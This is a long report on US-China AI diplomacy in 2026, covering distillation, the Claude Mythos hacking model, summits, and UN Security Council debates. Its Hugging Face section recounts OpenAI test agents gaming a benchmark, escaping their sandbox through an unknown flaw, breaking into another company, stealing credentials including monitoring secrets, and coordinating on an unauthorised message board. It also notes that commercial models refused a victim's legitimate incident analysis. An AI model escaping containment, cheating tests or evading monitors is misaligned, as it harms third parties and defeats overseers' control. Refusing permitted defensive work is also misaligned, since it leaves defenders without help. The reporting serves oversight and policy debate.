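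The dispute probably did more harm to contact between companies. The Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese members, though the information its members share about jailbreaks and dangerous abilities would be useful to any developer. Moonshot's engineers need to know how people misuse models at least as much as OpenAI's do, because Moonshot cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. The Forum was never likely to invite Chinese developers, but doing so became much harder once its members were also using it to trace those developers' accounts. A Chinese developer would now have reason to fear that anything it disclosed to the Forum could support sanctions against it.

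Some defences against distillation may make agreements harder to verify. The three agencies advised American companies that suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' answers without telling the customer, though the agencies wanted legitimate safety researchers to know about the changes. Chinese officials have to judge closed American models partly by what customers see. If a Chinese testing institute sent thousands of similar questions to Claude, its traffic could look like a distillation campaign, and secretly weakened answers would spoil its results. The institute could identify itself, but Anthropic does not sell to customers in China.

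Amodei acknowledged in July that safety tests would have to be global to be effective, with even the Chinese Communist Party taking part. He thought China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because these weapons threatened it too. Global tests would require Chinese developers to show outsiders their unreleased models while American agencies were looking for evidence of where those models' abilities had come from.

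## January to August 2026: Claude Mythos, the Beijing summit and rival international forums

At the start of 2026, the US and Chinese governments had held no official talks on AI since the single round in Geneva in May 2024. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but that it hadn't seemed interested. The administration's attitude changed in April, after Anthropic announced a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company decided not to sell it to the public.

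### What Mythos could do

Anthropic introduced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to crash it, steal data or take control. One that the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

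Mythos also found several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs on most of the world's servers, and combined them so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. Combining small flaws into a working attack normally takes an expert. Anthropic reported that the model did nearly all of this work without human guidance. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* cites an assessment in which Mythos wrote working attack code on the first attempt more than 83% of the time.

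Outsiders could check only some of Anthropic's claims at first, because the company withheld details of unfixed flaws. It also had an interest in making its product sound powerful. But by June, about 50 organisations using Mythos had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The organisations included competitors such as Google and Microsoft, which could have contradicted the figure.

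Some of these skills came from general improvements in the model, not from deliberate training in hacking. Other developers could therefore expect their own models to gain similar skills as the models got better at programming. Anthropic thought that many of these developers would have a comparable model within six to 12 months, and that some might release theirs without safeguards.

### Who received access and how China reacted

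Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Its 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

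None of the participants was Chinese. Amodei also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Semafor, citing the New York Times, described this as a refusal to give Beijing access. Anthropic had presented the model partly in terms of national competition, writing in its announcement that the US and its allies had to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

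Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, writes that Chinese officials at first suspected American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They later began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave its telecom and logistics systems exposed.

In a commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC explained that Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found flaws. Glasswing's members could learn about a flaw and fix their systems quickly, while Chinese companies had to find it themselves. This disadvantage is probably smaller for software such as Linux, whose maintainers publish their fixes. It is greater for programs written in China, which Glasswing's members had little reason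 to examine.

Chinese companies also saw a commercial threat. A writer for Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, warned that weaker developers could not distil the best models if American companies stopped selling them, and compared Anthropic's selective access to collecting protection money. Red Hot Cyber reported that Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company under US sanctions, had gathered other Chinese firms around its own security tools in an effort similar to Glasswing.

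By August, Chinese officials feared that the US might use Mythos as an offensive weapon, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Next Web. They were drafting possible responses, including sanctions on American AI companies, although these would have little effect on Anthropic because it does no business in China.

Mythos, a foreign model that could break into Chinese power companies, gave Beijing a more practical reason to talk than it had in 2024. American participants in that year's Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation had dismissed their worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. Sullivan thought China's sense of urgency had grown since then.

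### Preparations for the Beijing summit

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became alarmed after discussing Mythos with the heads of America's largest banks. He privately recommended that the government review future models before release. Technology companies objected, and the White House assured them that any reviews would be voluntary.

Bessent also led the American preparations for AI talks with China. David Sacks had stepped down as the White House's AI chief in March, though he remained an adviser. Bessent's Chinese counterpart in the preparations was Liao Min, a vice finance minister. The finance officials did not specialise in AI safety, but they were convenient organisers because they were already meeting to discuss trade.

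The Wall Street Journal reported before the summit that the two governments were considering regular meetings on AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. A senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI but had not decided how formal it should be.

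American AI companies gave the administration mixed advice. Industry insiders told the Los Angeles Times that they favoured narrow agreements on specific risks, like the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, over one broad deal. Anthropic had supported diplomacy, but some people at the company worried that Beijing would use talks to restrict American developers while China caught up.

### The executives and the readouts

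Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The executives he invited included Apple's Tim Cook, Elon Musk, and the heads of Boeing, Goldman Sachs and the chipmakers Micron and Qualcomm, according to a list Semafor published. Meta sent its president, Dina Powell McCormick. Jensen Huang of Nvidia was not on the original list, but he boarded the president's plane when it stopped for fuel in Alaska. Unnamed Nvidia sources later said the company had arranged this two days earlier, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

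Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was on the list. It did include Meta and Musk's SpaceX, which also train frontier models, but Semafor described the guests as companies that would benefit from open access to China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) says that Trump even brought the executives into the official talks, and that Xi encouraged them to strengthen cooperation with China and promised to open its market further. Xi's remarks concerned their business more than the safety of their models.

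On 14 May, during the summit, Anthropic, which was not taking part, published a report calling for measures to slow China's AI development and repeating its warnings about chip-control loopholes and distillation.

Bessent gave the most specific account of the AI discussions. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from obtaining the most powerful models. He also called it "of utmost importance" for the US to keep its lead, which he said was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, according to Lawder (2026) in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

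Both governments could support keeping AI away from terrorists and criminals. But a strict protocol would have placed most of the burden on Chinese developers, because they publish their models' weights. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings in July, warned that Beijing would see pressure on open models as an attempt to hold back its companies.

The governments' own summaries were less specific about AI than Bessent's interview. Wang's briefing on 15 May covered trade, Taiwan, Iran and student exchanges but did not mention AI. On the flight home that day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". When asked what kind, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued two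 days later, listed a Board of Trade, a Board of Investment and an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, but nothing about AI.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed the dialogue on 19 May, saying in reply to a question that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

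### Why the summit produced no AI forum

In Beijing, Trump and Xi created the two economic boards but set no date, agenda or participant list for the AI dialogue. The Next Web noted that the governments had not publicly agreed on what their guardrails would cover. Both governments were also preoccupied with trade, where they could announce results immediately.

Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that there was almost no support among Washington policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race. Bessent answered this concern by presenting the talks as a product of American leadership. The think tank ORF Middle East observed that this made cooperation depend on the US staying ahead, an awkward basis for a lasting forum with the country trying to catch up.

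The dispute over chips was also unresolved. Around the time of the summit, Washington approved sales of up to 75,000 H200 chips each to about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had not delivered any by late May. Trump first told reporters that the H200 had not come up in Beijing, then said it had. The dispute may have encouraged Beijing to hold back on AI, although there is no direct evidence that it caused the delay.

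Bessent had expected the first AI meeting within four to eight weeks. In July, Reuters reported that it would probably take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Quartz (2026) reported that Beijing still needed about a month to decide which ministries to send. China reportedly wanted technical rather than political discussions, as the Americans had wanted in 2024.

### The June cut-off and the G7 meeting

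On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public. Amazon researchers found prompts that got past the safeguards, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with senior officials, according to Fortune (2026). On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Fable and Mythos. Anthropic then withdrew Fable from the public altogether. By mid-July the government had lifted the restrictions on Fable but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

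Washington had used export controls mainly to keep technology from rivals, but this order also cut off customers in allied countries. The founder of Upstage, a South Korean AI company, responded by calling for his country to become as self-reliant as possible.

On 17 June, five days after the order, G7 leaders had lunch in Evian, France, with 11 technology executives, including Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, said that nobody there addressed the order "head-on". The participants found it easier to agree about China, according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*. They mentioned it several times as a serious competitor, partly because it had the energy to train powerful models.

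French President Emmanuel Macron said the G7 would create a platform for democracies to define standards for frontier models, and that ministers would meet in September to develop it. He wanted better regulation to prevent an authoritarian regime from obtaining frontier models. Altman asked for an international forum on standards for testing models. Mensch was wary of this idea because American companies could entrench their position abroad by writing standards that other countries adopted.

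The heads of the three leading American developers discussed international rules with seven governments at a meeting that treated China as the competitor. Like the Bletchley testing plan and the network of safety institutes, the proposed platform did not include Chinese companies. Common standards could still have improved the testing of American models, but the Chinese developers of the most widely used open-weight models would not have helped write them.

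### The UN in Geneva and the new organisation in Shanghai

Neither the heads of the American frontier developers nor the Trump administration officials arguing for tighter US control of AI went to Geneva in July for the UN's global dialogue on AI governance. The most prominent American executive there was Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, according to *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026). Microsoft, Google and Meta sent people, but the three executives who had met the G7 leaders a few weeks earlier did not attend. Altman had asked for an international forum in June, but he did not take his proposal to the Geneva meeting, which was open to China.

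China sent a large delegation of officials and executives. At a side meeting of a Chinese-led group of countries, dozens of them explained to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere how open-source AI could help the ministers' economies. Wang Jian, who designed Alibaba's cloud business and now runs a government-backed research institute, told Capelouto that Chinese AI could be a resource for other countries, much like energy. Chinese companies were more willing to attend a forum where they could offer a product than one where foreigners would question them about its dangers.

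Their audience was interested but cautious. Some officials disliked the secrecy about how Chinese developers had trained their models, or worried about political bias in the answers. The head of Tanzania's technology commission was developing a national model that local startups could build on with either Chinese or American AI. Cameroon's government was testing a small model for civil servants on IBM equipment.

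About a week later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, 29 countries joined China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. It is based in Shanghai, and its founding members include Pakistan but no major Western democracy, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). China presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI and agree on common rules and technical standards.

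Xi said at the conference that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He called on governments to encourage open source and to oppose placing one country's security above that of others, a clear reference to American export controls. Washington's June order, which had just caused Anthropic's foreign customers to lose access, had strengthened his case because nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a customer runs on its own computers.

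Chinese authorities were discussing restrictions on foreign access to the country's most capable models, Quartz reported, despite Beijing's commitment to openness. Kyle Chan, an expert on Chinese technology, wrote that China's AI diplomacy lacked substance, and an organisation with 29 members and no track record could easily become another example. The US State Department warned that Chinese offers of partnership led to dependence. The US had its own group of 35 countries, Pax Silica, which aimed to reduce its members' reliance on China.

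None of the three forums was suitable for working out what Washington and Beijing should do if a frontier model caused an accident. China was absent when the G7 met the leading American developers, and the Shanghai organisation did not include the US. The UN dialogue was open to both countries, but the heads of the most advanced American companies stayed away.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An accident of this kind happened the same month, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, on ExploitGym, a publicly available set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' use in cyberattacks and put the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

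The models looked for a way to cheat on the test. They found a previously unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's network and used it to reach the internet. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that they worked out that Hugging Face probably held the test answers, broke into its systems and took the answers from a database. Nobody had told the models to attack another company, and OpenAI thought they were pursuing a narrow goal to extreme lengths.

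The agents got into Hugging Face through the system that processes uploaded datasets. A malicious dataset made it run the attackers' code, and the agents then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

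Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Its staff had asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attackers' commands, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they looked like hacking attempts. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) estimated that the analysis took hours instead of days. Running GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company.

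Hugging Face used the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, mainly to reconstruct what the agents had done. Some accounts exaggerated its role. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), for example, described it as a weapon against the attack. Z.ai was not directly involved. It had published the weights a month earlier, and Hugging Face did not need its permission to use them.

David Sacks used the episode to argue that American developers should not restrict their models on tasks that Chinese ones performed without difficulty. Hugging Face had written that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures", but its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders needed open models, a position that suits a company built around them. He repeated the story at the Security Council in September. OpenAI offered another solution by giving Hugging Face access to a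 version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions for security work. Vetting defenders in this way can solve the problem, provided it happens before an attack.

### Why the incident mattered for notification

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after detecting the attack and publicly admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contained the intrusion. For at least part of the preceding week, its staff could not tell whether they were dealing with criminals, a foreign government or something else.

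This uncertainty would have been more dangerous if the victim had been Chinese. If the models had expected to find the answers on Alibaba's servers, Alibaba's engineers would have seen a fast, sophisticated attack and might eventually have traced it to an American company. Chinese officials, who already suspected that Washington could use American models as weapons, might have taken it for a government operation and retaliated. Washington could have promptly told them that the attack came from a failed test, that OpenAI was stopping it, and which systems the agents had entered. Alibaba could then have checked this against its own records, so Beijing would not have had to rely entirely on Washington's word.

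The idea of notification predated the break-in. American officials had considered an emergency channel before the May summit, and MacCarthy and Schonander suggested contact over urgent developments two days before Hugging Face announced the attack. But Bessent had described the planned talks as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors, whereas in this case OpenAI still had the models but had lost control of them. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during tests, which made it harder to dismiss OpenAI's experience as a freak accident.

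A government channel would still depend on prompt reports from the companies. Axios reported that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach. Its unreleased model had also escaped from other test environments without entering another company's systems. The two governments would have to decide whether to report such near misses to each other, which could reveal a secret model's abilities, or wait until somebody was harmed. In September, Bessent proposed that they notify each other of AI incidents related to national security, which might not have covered a break-in at a private company like Hugging Face.

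## September 2026: calls for a slowdown and the Security Council meeting with AI executives

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research needed to build their successors. By the end of September, the heads of several American developers had called for a slowdown. Two of them had asked for international rules at a UN Security Council meeting, where the US government rejected global rules.

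### The calls for a slower pace

The employees asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. A developer or country that slows down alone mainly helps its competitors. Each would lose less by being cautious if it could check that the others had slowed down too.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who run three of his main competitors, backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Their support was unusual, but it didn't oblige any of them to delay a product.

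In November, Amodei gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a US law for frontier developers. They would have to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test them and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

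If a company finished a model in January that was far better at AI research than its last one, a 90-day wait would prevent the company from using it to write code or run experiments for the next model until April. Testers would have those three months to look for signs that the model deceived people or sabotaged work, faults it might otherwise pass on to its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause, so staff could presumably continue developing the successor without the new model's help.

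### Whether a slowdown fits with keeping China behind

Amodei wants American developers to slow down and China to stay behind. He argued in January that chip controls and action against distillation create a lead, and that a slowdown uses part of that lead for safety. The export rules don't require American developers to use their lead that way, but the law he proposed in November would.

American models led Chinese ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. If Chinese developers kept up their pace and each 90-day wait delayed American progress by its full length, that lead would last through two waits and run out during the third. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because American engineers would keep working during each wait, and Chinese developers who learn from American models would get new ones later.

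Amodei's plan is more convincing as domestic policy than as an offer to China, because the two aims are harder to reconcile abroad. Safety tests would have to cover Chinese models too, as Amodei has acknowledged, so Beijing would have to let outsiders examine its developers' models while Washington, on Amodei's advice, denied those developers chips. Beijing might still accept a narrow ban on using AI to make biological weapons. It seems unlikely to accept a common limit on pace, which would preserve the American lead, unless it got chips or something else it wanted in return.

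### The replies from Washington and Beijing

President Trump mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all" in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September and promised not to hold back its growth, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He also wanted people to call the technology "superintelligence", because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. American officials who now use the word mean AI, not a system smarter than all humans.

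Trump said the government would watch AI through the Department of Justice. Roytburg reported that two days later, before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Prosecutors can punish someone who uses AI to commit a crime, but they usually act after the harm, and they can do much less about accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody ordered.

Axios reported that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes regulation to suit itself. The charge has some basis, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and compliance staff more easily than a startup can. Roytburg made a similar point about the rules that Altman and Amodei requested at the UN. But Anthropic had the top-ranked public model in November, so a power to block risky training would probably affect it before most of its competitors.

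Chinese state media dismissed the calls for a slowdown as part of a "Cold War playbook" for preserving American dominance and shutting China out of AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*. Trump argued that casting doubt on AI development would benefit China. Each objection makes sense against a different kind of slowdown, because China could catch up if only American developers slowed down but would stay behind if both countries slowed down equally. This leaves few kinds of slowdown that both governments could accept.

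Beijing supported some safety measures. On 14 September the Chinese authorities published a third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks, according to Zhang's (2026) article in the state-run Global Times, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. Trump wrote on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. This fairly described China's view on the pace of development but was wrong about global rules, which China's ambassador had requested at the Security Council the day before.

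### How France brought the subject to the Council

France held the Security Council's presidency in September and convened a ministerial meeting on AI and international security on the 23rd. It was the Council's 10,228th meeting, according to the schedule quoted in *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026) by the Chinese outlet Red Star News. It was also the Council's first meeting on AI to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Global Times called it the Council's second meeting on AI, overlooking those of 2024 and 2025.

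The French argued that AI was giving more people access to expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry that they could use for good or harm. By that reasoning, AI was a security matter, and the Security Council should take it up alongside the UN's development and technology bodies.

Recent accidents strengthened the French case. Days earlier, the UN's new scientific panel on AI had described how OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board when they escaped their tests and broke into Hugging Face. The panel concluded that there was no guarantee people could reliably control such agents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. While the Council was meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed to reporters in New York that another OpenAI agent had got into a government website about three months earlier,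 in June, and read files that were not public, The Indian Express reported.

French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired the meeting. He compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and said that AI's abilities should not grow faster than people's capacity to understand and control the risks. He wanted countries to write common rules within the UN. The four outside speakers were Yoshua Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Altman spoke in the chamber, while Amodei and Delangue spoke by video.

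### What the four speakers proposed

Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Council that some leading companies' systems had already acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection. He was worried about catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power in a few hands. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he wanted countries to agree on a definition of an AI incident and set up a shared system for reporting them. Without a common definition, one government might report a model that escaped from a test environment, while another might report a model only if it had damaged something outside that environment.

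Bengio also wanted international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, and he called for licensing of frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Licensing is stronger than reporting because a government can refuse a licence before a system causes harm. Neither of the two frontier executives went that far in their proposals to the Council.

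Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He feared that people might lose control of AI's future altogether, or that one person, company or country might use the most powerful models to impose its views on everyone else.

He asked for international standards for measuring models' capabilities and assessing their risks. Under his proposal, companies would report and classify incidents quickly and accurately, and governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts would have secure channels to share information about new weaknesses and threats. For instance, if a model found a flaw in software that power stations use, operators in several countries could repair it before attackers learned the details. Chinese companies had no such arrangement for the flaws that Claude Mythos found in the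 spring.

It was less clear whether Altman wanted China to help write the standards. He said that the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone" and that democratic processes and accountable governments should shape them, which would seem to exclude Beijing. But he also reminded the Council that rival countries had cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Báo Gia Lai's *AI trở thành vấn đề an ninh quốc tế* reported that OpenAI had called two days earlier for the US to lead an international effort on safety and security standards. A US-led effort would suit OpenAI, but Chinese officials would probably see it as another exclusive club.

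Altman added that OpenAI had slowed its own development in the past over safety concerns and would do so again. Neither Roytburg nor Asharq Al-Awsat names the model or gives a date, so the delay's effect on OpenAI is hard to judge.

Amodei said that four years earlier AI could barely write a line of code, but now it wrote most of Anthropic's code and solved famous open problems in mathematics. He thought that another year or two of progress, perhaps less, would produce the equivalent of a country of geniuses in data centres. He also expected benefits, and cited a molecular machine that Anthropic had just announced, which might lead to a new way of editing genes.

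The dangers he described were misuse, for example by terrorists making biological weapons, and loss of control. He considered them serious enough for the Security Council and not just for economics and technology ministries. His proposal had three steps:

1. Countries would start with narrow agreements that all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
2. They would build systems for evaluation and verification, so that states could assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their promises.
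3. They would adopt common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and notify each other of AI incidents important to global security.

The ban would add little by itself, because the Biological Weapons Convention has outlawed the development of these weapons since 1975 and the US and China both belong to it. The convention has no inspection system, so its members cannot reliably check on each other. A new agreement would be more useful if it required governments to make developers test their models and block dangerous answers. Other countries could confirm compliance only with the tools from the second step.

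Those tools would require American developers to concede more than Chinese ones, because foreign testers need the developer's help to test closed American models but can test Chinese open-weight models without it. If China asked for the same access to Claude that American government testers get, Anthropic would have to choose between allowing verification and following its policy of keeping its models away from Chinese organisations.

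In 2023 Jack Clark, Amodei's co-founder, had mainly asked the Security Council for reliable tests. Amodei wanted states to use tests to hold each other to agreements. He also promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary, but argued that no single company could manage the risks.

Delangue, the head of the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked, wanted developers to disclose more about such incidents, perhaps through compulsory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He thought the greatest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He argued that more open-source AI would spread AI capabilities more evenly, and cited his company's use of a Chinese model after the attack. His position on open models was closer to Beijing's than to those of the other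 two executives.

He also objected to descriptions of AI that make it sound human or borrow images from science fiction, because they can frighten people needlessly. In the same meeting, Barrot compared the state of AI to the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Full agent traces would help other companies recognise a similar attack, but OpenAI and Anthropic have good reasons to resist publishing them. A trace may contain unpatched software flaws. It also records how a frontier model works through a long task, which is what a developer needs for distillation. A more practical rule might require companies to give the full trace to vetted investigators and publish a shorter version.

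### Whether DeepSeek and Moonshot took part

DeepSeek and Moonshot almost certainly did not address the Council. Before the meeting, two unnamed sources told Reuters that DeepSeek would brief the Council, according to The Straits Times. One of them said that Moonshot and other Chinese companies were also invited. The same source said that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not plan to attend and that arrangements could change at the last minute. Several outlets repeated the story without mentioning that arrangements could change.

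*AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that a French official named the four people who would brief the Council the day before the meeting, and none came from a Chinese company. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), published afterwards by China's state news agency, lists the same four as the invited speakers, and Chinese state media would be unlikely to leave out a Chinese company. Global Times had already quoted experts who saw the invitation as a sign of Chinese firms' growing role in global discussions of AI.

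It remains unclear whether either company sent someone to listen or submitted a written statement. Neither responded to Reuters before the meeting, so it is also unclear whether they declined, lacked permission or never settled the arrangements. No Chinese company had briefed the Council at its AI meetings in 2023, 2024 or 2025 either. The Council heard from a Chinese scientist, Zeng Yi, in 2023, but the only Chinese speaker in 2026 was the country's ambassador.

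### The American and Chinese statements

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, and Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, took opposite positions on global rules for AI. dpa-AFX quoted both, and etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026) summarised Fu's speech.

| Subject | Kratsios, for the US | Fu, for China |
|---|---|---|
| Global rules | Rejected any "globalist scheme of control" | Wanted a consensus-based system of global governance as soon as possible |
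| Cooperation | Share best practices so that each country can build its own expertise | Develop technical standards, emergency response and cross-border cooperation |
| Pace | Rapid progress is no reason for a pause | Give development and security equal importance |
| Companies | Rely on responsible companies, work with developers on testing, and use existing law | Make technology giants accept legal regulation and public oversight |
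| Access to technology | Keep the US in the lead | End monopolies and exclusive groups, and promote open source |

Altman and Amodei had asked for common standards and systems for reporting incidents. They were closer to the Chinese ambassador than to Kratsios, the US representative, on whether the world needed new rules. Kratsios told the Council that governments could not govern a technology they did not understand. Amodei's second step was partly meant to give governments that understanding by letting them assess frontier models, but Kratsios wanted each country to develop it for itself.

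Kratsios opposed a global regulator but said the US supported international dialogue. Earlier that week, his government had proposed that Washington and Beijing notify each other of serious AI incidents. Roytburg saw a gap between the administration's public position and its private diplomacy, but the gap is smaller than it looks because a channel between two governments does not create a global regulator.

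The global rules Fu supported were less demanding than they sounded. CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), a Russian summary of Politico's reporting, says he called for restrictions, but the measures it lists are technical standards, better regulation and emergency planning. Fu proposed no limit on training, and there is no sign that he offered to let foreigners test Chinese models before release. China regulates its companies more than the US regulates its own, with rules on algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content. These rules address some of the problems Fu raised, such as misinformation, more directly than they address loss of control.

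Much of Fu's speech repeated China's complaint about American technology policy. He accused unnamed major powers of using monopoly to seek "digital hegemony" and of making other countries choose sides. He argued that this would split technical standards and make systems incompatible, which would endanger global security. The argument has some merit, because incident reports are harder to compare when countries use different standards, but it would favour Beijing in its dispute with Washington over chips even if AI posed no danger. On military AI, he largely restated China's earlier position that countries should avoid an arms race and leave the final decision to humans.

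The other members were also divided. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said technology leaders were right to tell governments not to leave the prevention of disasters to them alone. Russia wanted each country to decide on human control for itself, and any dialogue to take place between governments. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation in Shanghai, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

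The meeting was a briefing, with no resolution to vote on. The US and China can each veto a resolution, so a binding one on standards would pass only if each country voted for it or abstained.

### Later UN debates and the Manchester Compact

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate that month, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. António Guterres, in his last speech there as secretary-general, made a nonbinding request that the leading AI countries share information about new risks and work together on testing.

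The Security Council discussed technology again on 24 November, in an open debate held by Latvia on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Amar Ujala's *संयुक्त राष्ट्र* (2026) reported that India's ambassador was concerned that terrorists would misuse AI and wanted humans to remain responsible for autonomous weapons. Sada El-Balad's *الصين* reported that Fu again opposed technology barriers and an overly broad idea of national security, and asked for the UN to be the main channel for governing technology. The debate focused more on technology in war and peacekeeping than on the incident reports and model tests that the executives had requested in September.

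Britain was preparing to take those subjects to the G20, and Miliband had told the Council that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point and improve itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had wanted tools to control the same process.

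The G20 has an advantage over the other groups that discussed AI in 2026 because it includes both the US and China, unlike the G7 or the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and is much smaller than the UN General Assembly. But it works by consensus, so either government could insist on weaker wording, and its declarations are not binding.

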